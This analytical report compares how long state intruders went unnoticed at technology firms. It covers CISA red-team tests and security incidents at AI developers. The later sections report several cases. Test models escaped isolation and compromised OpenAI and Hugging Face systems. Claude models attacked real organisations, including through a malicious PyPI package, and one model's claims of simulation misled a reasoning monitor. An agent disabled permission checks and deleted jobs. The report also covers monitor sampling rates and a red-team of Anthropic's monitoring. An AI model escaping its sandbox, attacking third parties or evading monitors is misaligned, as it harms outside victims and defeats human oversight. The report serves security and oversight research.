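| 15th, 16:28 | Intruder gets into the internal wiki and bug database |
| 16th, 14:36 | Intruder creates an account that looks like an employee's |
| 22nd, 14:18 | Intruder installs Sliver, a remote-control tool |
| Over the next day | Intruder downloads 76 code repositories to a Cloudflare server |
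| 23rd, 15:58 | Intruder adds a service account to an administrator group |
| 23rd, 16:00 | Automated alert reaches the security team |
| 23rd, 16:35 | Staff disable the service account |
| 24th, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |

The dwell time at Cloudflare was a little over nine days. The credentials came from a breach the month before at Okta, which handles sign-ins for other companies. Cloudflare knew about the breach and had meant to replace all the stolen credentials, but it left one access token and three accounts unchanged because it mistakenly believed nobody used them.

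The alert came two minutes after the intruder triggered it by adding the account to the administrator group. Prince and colleagues mention no alert for the intruder's earlier actions, which included searching the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", creating a fake employee and installing a well-known hacking tool.

Cloudflare could not confirm that the 76 repositories had left its systems but treated them as stolen. They made up 0.6% of its 11,904 repositories, and nearly all concerned sensitive matters such as backups, remote access and how its global network runs.

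Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state and wanted lasting access to that network. Prince and colleagues attribute the intruder's failure to access controls, firewall rules and the physical security keys that staff use to sign in. Those barriers had held for nine days before anyone detected the intruder, so detection was only partly responsible for the failure.

Afterwards, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems. It hired CrowdStrike, which found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare also published the intruder's addresses and file fingerprints so that other firms affected by the Okta breach could search their own logs.

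### Microsoft, January 2024

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group in Russia's foreign intelligence service, the agency behind the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft (2024) announced on 19 January that its security team had detected the group in its corporate systems a week earlier. The intrusion began in late November, so the dwell time was roughly 43 to 52 days.

The group got in by password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts, and found an old test account that needed no second proof of identity. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) explains that the group then took over a forgotten test application with high privileges and used it to give its own applications access to mailboxes. The group that used BRICKSTORM exploited the same kind of permission. It also connected through home internet addresses that ordinary people were using, which made lists of suspicious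 addresses almost useless.

Microsoft found the intrusion by reviewing logs of how applications read its mail, helped by what it already knew about the group's habits. This resembles threat hunting, but Microsoft has not said what prompted the review. It now offers customers a detection rule that flags any application given full access to mailboxes, but has not said whether it used such a rule itself that November.

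By 12 January the group had copied emails and attachments from some senior leaders and from staff in the security and legal departments. Microsoft caught the intrusion within two months and initially saw no evidence that the group had reached any source code. But in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had since used passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. In February the group had also increased some of its attacks, such as password spraying, as much as tenfold.

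Some of the stolen messages were correspondence with US government agencies. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* ordered agencies to go through their stolen emails and replace any exposed credentials. Friedman (2024) reports in *CISA issues emergency directive to address email compromises* that Microsoft and CISA had notified every federal agency whose correspondence they identified. Microsoft also warned other organisations the group was targeting.

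### Ribbon Communications, 2025

Ribbon Communications, a Texas company that makes technology to connect phone and data networks, is a more recent case. It may also have detected the intruders itself, but the published accounts don't make this clear. Paganini (2025), in *Suspected Chinese actors compromise U.S. Telecom firm Ribbon Communications*, quotes the company's statement that it "became aware" of them in early September 2025. Like F5's "learned", the phrase doesn't show who noticed first.

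Ribbon's preliminary finding was that the intruders may have entered as early as December 2024, which would mean a dwell time of about nine months. Vicens reported for Reuters that they had gone undetected for nearly a year, which better fits the period up to the disclosure in late October. The intruders reached some customer files on two laptops. Ribbon described them only as "reportedly associated with a nation-state actor", so it may have relied on someone else to identify them, though not necessarily to find them.

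### What gave the intruders away

At Cloudflare and FireEye, a change to an account raised the alarm. Cloudflare's was a new administrator, and FireEye's was a second phone for login codes. Intruders make such changes to keep or widen their access, and a firm can write a simple rule to report them. At Microsoft, the important records were those of mail being read. The unusual traffic at Kaspersky could have been stolen data leaving the network or just the intruders sending commands.

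Long log retention seems to have helped firms reconstruct these intrusions more than notice them. Kaspersky used event logs to trace how the malware had moved between computers. Cloudflare could date the intruder's steps to the second, but it needed only nine days of logs for this. Neither Google nor Microsoft has said how far back its records went. Stamos found that the companies that responded best to Aurora had collected their logs in one place, though many were presumably acting on a warning from Google.

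Stamos also warned that logs are useless without staff to read them, and these firms did have the advantage of enough staff. FireEye's team followed up an alert that is usually harmless, and Cloudflare's analysts began investigating 12 minutes after their alert, on a public holiday. A firm with nobody free to investigate might have dismissed both alerts.

The intruders also tried to learn what their victims knew. At Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard first targeted emails about itself, and the group that broke into Kaspersky wanted the company's research on state hackers. At Cloudflare, the intruder read tickets about the response to the Okta breach. Datamation's *China's Aurora Attack Was Really a Counterespionage Effort* quotes someone at one Aurora target who believed the intruders were looking for the names of people under court-ordered surveillance. A firm that discusses its suspicions by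 email may therefore warn the intruder, who can then destroy evidence, as the intruders at Kaspersky did.

### Twelve cases compared

The table sets these intrusions beside the others at technology firms. The year is the one in which somebody found the intruder.

| Firm | Year | Days unseen | First to notice | Signal | What the intruder took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Aurora) | 2009 | Not disclosed | Own staff | Odd activity on its screens | Intellectual property |
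| Kaspersky (Duqu 2.0) | 2015 | Several months | Own staff | Unusual traffic during a product test | Technical and research information |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2020 | At least 6 | Own software | Orion server downloading a hacking tool | No sign of theft |
| FireEye | 2020 | At most about 260 | Own staff | Second phone for login codes | Its security-testing tools |
| SolarWinds | 2020 | At least 681 | A customer, FireEye | Backdoor in an Orion update | Probably source code; emails |
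| Microsoft (Storm-0558) | 2023 | 32 for the forged logins; unknown for the key | A customer, the State Department | Unexpected application reading mail | A signing key; customers' emails |
| Cloudflare | 2023 | 9 | Own software | New member of an administrator group | 76 code repositories, treated as stolen |
| Microsoft (Midnight Blizzard) | 2024 | About 43 to 52 | Own staff | Logs of applications reading mail | Emails, then access to source code |
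| F5 | 2025 | Not disclosed; 587 to 678 by an anonymous account | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Source code and details of flaws |
| Ribbon Communications | 2025 | About 270 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Access to customer files |
| Unnamed IT services provider (BRICKSTORM) | 2025 | At least 18 months | Volexity, investigating at a customer | Trail from the customer's infected devices | Not disclosed |
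| Other technology firms (BRICKSTORM) | 2025 | Average of 393 across all victims | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Source code and emails in several cases |

The table omits Okta because Prince and colleagues do not say who broke into it, BeyondTrust because the known attacks were on customers' appliances, and RSA because the Cyber Safety Review Board mentions its 2011 breach only in passing.

Victims found the intruder themselves in six of the 12 entries, and outsiders notified them in three. For the other three, nobody has said publicly who noticed first. Victims were therefore first in six of the nine cases where the answer is known, or 67%.

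Firms that detected an intrusion themselves rarely did so in time to prevent theft. Of the six firms, only Palo Alto Networks found no sign of stolen data. Cloudflare kept the intruder out of its main network but had to assume it had lost code. Google, Kaspersky, FireEye and Microsoft each discovered the intruder after it had taken something.

### Why 67% is not a detection rate

The percentage is uncertain even as a description of the table. The internal share would be 50% if outsiders had reported all three unexplained entries and 75% if the victims had found them all. The last entry also represents an unknown number of firms.

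Counting every victim would change the result much more. The list counts Google once, as a firm that found its own intruder, and omits the companies it warned. If ten of those were technology firms that first heard of the intrusion from Google, adding them would bring the total to six internal detections and 13 external notifications, and lower the internal share to 32%. SolarWinds followed the same pattern: FireEye found the backdoor, and most other victims heard about it from someone else. A list of well-known discoveries will include the firm that found the campaign but leave out many of the firms it warned.

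Firms also have more reason to publicize an intrusion they found themselves, because the discovery makes them look good. Kaspersky's announcement was partly an advertisement for the product that caught the intruder, and Cloudflare used its account to promote the kind of security tools it sells. Both still published technical details that helped other victims, and Cloudflare was frank about the credentials it had failed to replace. But a firm that learned of its intruder from the police would have little to gain from publishing such a detailed account.

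Companies listed on US stock exchanges may have to disclose a breach even if it is embarrassing, but they can evidently do so without saying who detected it. TelecomTV's *Optical vendor Ribbon suffers ‘cybersecurity incident’* reports that Ribbon's disclosure was on page 57 of a quarterly report. Microsoft was more open about Midnight Blizzard and attached its public announcement to a securities filing, although it had seen no material effect on its operations (Microsoft, 2024).

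Other cases are well known partly because an outsider exposed them. The State Department's discovery led to a government review of Microsoft, and FireEye's led to Senate hearings and a lawsuit against SolarWinds. Those proceedings produced much of the public evidence about both intrusions. If either company had quietly removed the intruder in the first week, there might be no public record, and the table would be missing a successful detection.

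The total number of state intrusions at technology firms is unknown too. CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of the state-sponsored intrusions it tracked in the sector in the year to March 2026 to groups linked to China, according to TechInformed's *China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions*, but the total is unstated. About 70 of Mandiant's 2025 cases were at high-tech firms. If 16% of those were espionage, that one consultancy handled roughly 11 in a year, almost as many as the table's 12 entries for 16 years.

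## Tests in which hired attackers acted as a state intruder

Case reports leave out the intrusions that nobody found, and investigators often have to guess when the others began. A red-team test avoids both problems because authorised specialists break into an organisation as a hostile group would and record everything they do, including when they got in and what they did undetected.

CISA runs such tests for US government bodies and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities. It seldom publishes the results, but four of its advisories, dated February 2023 to August 2026, cover tests at five unnamed organisations. Four of the five had asked for the test, and CISA arranged the outline with a few "trusted agents" inside each, leaving the security staff to notice the testers. The fifth was a federal agency, which CISA can test without asking.

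### How long the testers stayed

The first test ran for three months in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. CISA (2023) considered the operator's security mature. The testers found no easy way in among more than three million internet addresses, so they sent deceptive emails, which fooled two of the first seven recipients. They then gained control of every workstation the operator managed through one central system. They never got into the two sensitive systems the operator had set as targets, because a login code stopped them at one and they ran out of time at the other. The operator gave no sign of noticing them while they were trying to stay hidden.

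At the federal agency, CISA used a longer kind of test called SILENTSHIELD, which measures how long a state intruder could stay unseen. The test lasted about eight months in 2023. During the first five, the testers took over the agency's Windows network and crossed from it into another federal organisation. The agency's security operations centre, the team that watches for intruders, did not ask about any of this activity or seem to be investigating it. CISA then told the centre about the test and worked with its staff for the remaining three months.

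Five months is about 150 days, somewhat longer than Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage. But the test has no true dwell time, because CISA ended the intrusion by revealing it, and the testers might otherwise have stayed much longer. The five months also include the time the testers spent looking for a way in, so they had access for a little less time.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, describes a test of about three months at another infrastructure operator. The testers' deceptive emails failed, but they found a backdoor apparently left behind after earlier security testing. CISA considered the backdoor dangerous enough to send the operator an official warning, and the defenders started hunting only after that. In Mandiant's terms, this would be external notification. Within about two weeks of getting in, the testers had taken over a domain controller.

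The two newest tests ran at the same time and used similar methods. One organisation, in the government services sector, never noticed the testers, while the other, a water utility, cut off the first three computers they reached after 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*).

### When the testers tried to get caught

At both infrastructure operators, the testers finished by staging 13 actions that ought to provoke a response. The table combines a few similar ones.

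| Staged action | Operator tested in 2022 | Operator in the November 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning other machines on the network | No reaction | No report of the scan itself |
| Listing all accounts and computers | Stopped partway; machine isolated | Tool identified; testers briefly lost some access |
| Sending out 1 GB of mock sensitive data | No reaction | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded |
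| Unencrypted traffic from a workstation to the internet | No reaction | Blocked |
| Locking several administrators out | No reaction | Accounts reopened within minutes; no active response |
| Creating administrators on single machines | No reaction | Rights removed automatically; nobody alerted |
| Creating an administrator for the whole network | No reaction | Alert switched off; it worked on a second try |
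| Moving between machines as an administrator | No reaction | No reaction |
| Unencrypted traffic from a domain controller to the internet | No reaction | No reaction |
| Placing a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Removed by antivirus | Removed by security software |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

Ten of the 13 actions drew no reaction in 2022. According to CISA's summary, the operator detected nothing even at this stage, but CISA's own results list three reactions. Still, antivirus software dealt with one and ordinary users reported another, so only the reaction to the account listing suggests that the operator's monitoring was working.

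Creating the new administrator account is the most informative of these actions because a similar change exposed the intruder at Cloudflare within two minutes. The second operator already had a rule to detect this, but someone had turned it off, so buying another product would not have helped. When the operator turned the rule back on and the testers repeated the action, the alert appeared.

The data transfer went worse for the defenders than the table shows. The testers tried to send the whole gigabyte at once, but a proxy (a server that relays traffic to the internet) apparently blocked it, so they sent it in 100 MB pieces. Hours later the defenders blocked the testers' domain and removed their access to the machine. This would count as a very fast detection in incident-response statistics, even though the testers already had the data.

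The second operator did better overall, but its defenders had been fighting the testers for weeks by then and were presumably alert. CISA also couldn't see everything the defenders did in response, so the results are a weak basis for ranking the two operators.

### Alerts that nobody read

Several organisations had evidence of the testers' activity but did not act on it. At the federal agency, EDR caught and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the one in the first phishing email, but the security staff did not always review EDR alerts as part of their daily work. At the second infrastructure operator, EDR blocked a malicious file from the testers' emails and raised an alert, but nobody opened it.

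At the government-sector organisation, the testers got into the security team's email and saw low- and medium-severity alerts about their own activity arrive and go unanswered. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that ordinary business activity was setting off thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the real ones.

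A rough calculation shows how false alarms can hide an intruder. Suppose a team receives 5,000 alerts a day, an intruder causes four of them, and the analysts have time to open 100. If they pick at random, the chance that they open at least one of the four is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. If they start with the most severe, as most teams would, and more than 100 false alarms outrank the real alerts, the chance is zero. If better rules removed 4,500 false alarms, analysts who opened 100 of the remaining 500 at random would have a 59% chance of opening at least one real alert.

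Analysts may also open an alert and misjudge it. The government-sector organisation's analysts looked at a genuine alert about one of its management servers, but marked it as a false alarm because they could not work out who owned the server. SolarWinds made a similar mistake when it gave its customers' reports the lowest severity score. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the government-sector analysts had no written procedure for escalating problems, so they waited when they were unsure. The organisation had several security operations centres with different EDR products, and none could see the others' alerts.

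### Missing records and false dates

In other cases, defenders lacked the evidence or didn't analyse it. The federal agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the end of a five-month intrusion it would have lost those from at least the first two months. It had moved some records into long-term storage, where nobody analysed them. Its defenders didn't monitor internet domain lookups, the kind of record that would have shown SUNBURST's activity, because they thought their parent organisation was doing it. The second infrastructure operator had no EDR on a group of older machines, and the testers stayed on them for months.

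A bug in one of the testers' programs sent a conspicuous 8 GB of traffic through the federal agency's network in a single afternoon, but the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual. The tools checked mainly for known malicious files and addresses, which the testers had avoided.

The same test gives rare direct evidence that investigators get dates wrong. The testers had changed the timestamps on their files, which led the agency's forensic analysts to misjudge when the intrusion had happened. In a real case, nobody would have had the correct dates for comparison. CISA does not give the size or direction of the error, so the test can't be used to correct published dwell times, but it gives good reason to doubt any based on file timestamps alone.

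### Noticing an intruder without removing it

System administrators at the federal agency spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour without telling the security operations centre. The testers watched them search, then reinstalled their own software under a different name and set it to connect to a different server. Staff also discussed live investigations using accounts on the network that the testers controlled.

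The agency had an even better chance to detect the break-in early on. Soon after getting in, the testers told the trusted agents that one of the agency's servers lacked a security update. The agency took more than two weeks to install it and never examined the affected servers thoroughly, though CISA believes doing so would have uncovered the break-in. When the defenders found one of the testers' programs, they wrote a YARA rule that detected several similar copies. The rule missed the six other families of tools the testers were using, and the published rules for BRICKSTORM have the same weakness.

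Once CISA had warned them, the second infrastructure operator's defenders cut the testers' access to four machines over several weeks. They spotted one compromised management server because somebody was using its key at odd hours and for unusually long sessions. Fully dealing with that server would have required shutting it down and interrupting hundreds of other systems. The testers and trusted agents eventually asked the defenders to watch without intervening so that the test could continue, and nobody knows whether they would have removed the testers completely. The defenders saw far less of what happened on the Windows side of the network.

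After the water utility's defenders responded quickly, the trusted agents let the testers onto an ordinary computer to see what would have happened if the defenders had missed them. From there the testers took control of the whole Windows network and could read every employee's email. The defenders found them again on a machine at the entrance to the utility's industrial network and isolated it. Paganini reports that the defenders' cloud alerts also worked, but only after the testers were inside the cloud accounts. So a team that reacts to a malicious email in minutes may still miss much of what follows. The second half of this test is the better guide to how defenders would do against groups that avoid EDR, such as the one behind BRICKSTORM.

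WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's result to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, and it plays down the importance of budget. WaterISAC shares security information among water utilities, so it has some reason to favour an encouraging explanation, and two organisations are too few to separate these causes. But the explanation fits the federal agency, whose defenders began spotting new attempts to spread once they used EDR alerts in their daily work.

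The agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people), rebuilt groups of servers from scratch, and set up a process to detect servers that send unusual traffic to the internet. CISA reports that the agency responded faster to known techniques. But the agency made that progress while meeting weekly with the testers, and only another unannounced test could show whether it lasted.

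### How far the results reach

Only one of the five organisations, the water utility, detected the testers' entry without help. Even if CISA had picked the five at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all organisations that would do so would run from 0.5% to 72%. The sample was not random, because four of the organisations had volunteered, and may have been unusually conscientious or unusually worried, and because CISA chose which results to publish.

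CISA says that its testers usually get into the directory that controls accounts on a Windows network, and that few defenders can secure and monitor this directory quickly and effectively. The failures it has published are therefore probably not isolated cases, at least among the organisations it tests.

The tests differ from real espionage in ways that mostly favour the defenders. At the federal agency, the testers left the system logs intact, though a real intruder might have deleted them. They reported dangerous flaws as they found them, and had to work quickly because the tests lasted three months, while a state group can wait. However, the water utility's trusted agents gave the testers a fresh start, which a real intruder would have had to get without help.

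CISA describes none of the five as a technology firm or an AI developer. A large technology firm probably has more analysts than a water utility, but its engineers also create far more unusual activity for an intruder to hide in, so it's unclear how the results would apply there. A comparable test at an AI developer would have to run for months without the security team's knowledge and include a staged theft of a file as large as a model's weights. The developer would need to publish which steps raised an alert, how long each alert went unanswered, and whether anyone stopped the copying before it finished.

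## What AI developers have noticed and missed

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a state stealing the weights of a frontier AI model. It may not have happened, it may have happened without anyone noticing, or a developer or government may know of a theft and be keeping it quiet.

The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model is more reassuring if such a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has copied one. If nine in ten such thefts would become public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 1%. If only two in ten would, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. The 10% figure is invented, but the incidents at AI developers give some idea of which case is more realistic.

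Another well-known kind of copying is distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that AI companies based in China were using distillation on American models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation requires a great many requests to the developer's own service, which the developer can examine.

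### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times, which first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI.

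OpenAI has not disclosed who noticed the break-in or the intruder's dwell time. The public learned of the break-in from a newspaper's sources, between 431 and 460 days after the staff did, depending on the date of the April meeting.

The executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they may well have been right. But attribution is difficult even for specialists, and the FBI could not check their conclusion because it did not know about the intrusion.

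### Linwei Ding's uploads at Google

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the data centres that train its AI models. According to the US indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied the material into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The first indictment covered more than 500 files. They described Google's chips and the software that runs them, and did not include model weights.

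Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, 560 days after Ding's first upload, when it detected him uploading more files from China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

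| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First upload to last upload in the main series | 346 |
| First upload to Google's first alert | 560 |
| Last upload in the main series to its discovery | 241 |
| First upload to discovery of the main series | 587 |

Google detected this internally, but its staff found the main series of uploads only after learning about the start-up. Their records of his activity evidently went back at least 587 days, more than six times the 90 days that many firms keep. With 90 days of logs, Google would have seen only the last few uploads and might have believed his explanation.

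A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China, so the entry records wrongly showed him at work.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The espionage offence covers anyone who intends or knows that a theft will benefit a foreign government, even if they don't work for one. He therefore doesn't count as a state intruder, meaning a person or group under a government's direction. But a state could have used the same method by recruiting an engineer in a similar job.

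### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April an outsider told the company about misuse by a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it for purposes outside their work.

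The key had worked for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data or breach Anthropic's core network. In incident-response terms, this was an external notification after about 14 days of access to Mythos Preview, and the 90 minutes were Anthropic's response time after that notification.

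A press account from the same month may describe the same event. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum had accessed Mythos using the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They had located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training start-up. Anthropic found no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Both accounts involve a contractor and Mythos, but the means of access seem different, and published sources don't establish whether there was one incident or two.

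Anthropic's data-labelling platforms also had a longer-lasting fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, they ran without the filters that should stop a model from helping with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught, so nobody reviewing that log could have noticed anything wrong.

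Anthropic still had the transcripts and used another model to search them for harmful requests, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from its own teams or from people testing the safeguards, and staff who read the 62 found no clear misuse. The company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, whose screening was often weak.

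State-backed applicants are a realistic worry. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for its stock-market listing, disclosed that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there. North Korean IT workers get into other companies this way, but the passage the article quotes doesn't link the applicants to any country.

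### AI models that broke into real companies

The developers' own models caused the best-documented intrusions of 2026. OpenAI tested the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that the models got past the controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, and then systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

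Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its systems, so for Hugging Face this was internal detection. It announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's teams saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, but nobody escalated it. Casar (2026), a US congressman, highlights this passage in a letter to Anthropic.

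#### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs, found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told to attack a practice target and that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

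The earliest of the three incidents took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The review also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that it had missed in its first search. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for between 182 and 242 days. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of the four incidents,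 this search found the same four and nothing else as bad.

Anthropic's staff found all four incidents, but only after another company's announcement gave them a reason to look. The customers who found BRICKSTORM in their backups were in a similar position. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and whose job it was to read them, and he says Anthropic did not answer. It should be easy to write an alert for an internet connection from a supposedly sealed environment.

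Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *Anthropic Risk Report*, challenging Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models. He asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" His question is a good one, although he goes too far in describing all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access. Anthropic selected runs in which it believed access was possible.

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught them. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. These tests give some evidence about Anthropic's current defences, but the monitors had an advantage because their designers already knew what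 had happened.

Outside testers who were watching for such behaviour found it much faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July and deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets. The institute reported this on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so detection took at most ten days.

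#### How much of its own traffic Anthropic checks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the sampling rates from the report. One monitor covers all the reasoning from common coding agents. Another samples 25% of those agents' most consequential actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The commentary places the incidents from the cybersecurity tests in the 0.2% category.

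Detection is still possible at a low sampling rate because these runs were long. If the monitor samples 0.2% of individual requests at random, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰) of sampling at least one request from a run of 500, but only a 4% chance for a run of 20. Detection also requires the monitor to recognise the sampled request as malicious.

In one incident, an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The incident came to light only because people noticed the missing jobs, and an intruder who had only copied files from the cluster would have left no such sign.

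A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. This is the closest thing to a red-team test of an AI developer's detection that has been published, though it did not cover the theft of weights.

### None of these intruders was a state

| Case | Intruder | Time unnoticed | First to notice |
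|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Unidentified; a private individual, in OpenAI's view | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | 560 days to the first alert, 587 to the main uploads | Google's staff |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractors | About 14 days | An outsider |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models | Not disclosed; first sign at OpenAI about seven weeks earlier | Hugging Face |
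| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Claude models | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's test, January 2026 | A Claude model | 182 to 242 days | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR |

No government is known to have been behind any of these cases. The intruders were an unidentified hacker, an employee, some contractors and the developers' own software. The table therefore can't show how long a state intruder would go undetected at an AI developer, and six cases that happened to become public would be a poor sample anyway.

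The cases are still discouraging, because most of these intruders should have been easier to notice than state groups, which delete logs and avoid the machines that defenders watch. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its models' actions and found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The contractors sent their requests to Anthropic's own service.

Developers probably guard their weights more closely than a test environment or a labelling platform, so a company that missed a badly configured test might still notice somebody copying terabytes from its most protected servers. None of the six cases shows whether it would, because nobody in them is known to have tried to take weights.

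In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A state agency with hundreds of hackers could presumably do the same, although an intruder inside the company would still be far from obtaining its model weights.

### The RAND security levels

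The most widely used scale for securing model weights comes from a 2024 RAND study. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer can probably stop. The study also gives a rough size for each type of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
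| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale grades whether a developer can prevent a theft. It counts monitoring as a defence, but a developer's level does not indicate the dwell time of an intrusion or the chance of detecting it. A developer at SL3 might fail to stop a state from stealing and find out within a day, or never find out.

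On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that neither is fully at level 3.

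Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, because an outsider can't see most of a company's controls and may underrate it, or may overrate it by believing what it publishes. It is therefore uncertain whether Anthropic is slightly above or below level 3.

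The objection matters much less for states, because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* reaches a similar conclusion. The report says that Anthropic's safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-days, and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the standard needed to stop them. A company has little reason to exaggerate its weakness in a document that investors and customers will read.

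Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the scope in more detail, excluding state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders include anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, however little they know about hacking. Since RAND's level 3 includes insiders, excluding them could by itself put Anthropic just below that level, which would fit the Financial Times account.

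Moving up the scale would be expensive. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen told the newspaper the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. This could help them detect intrusions as well as prevent them, since an agency may know about an intrusion before the victim does.

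### What the developers state about detection

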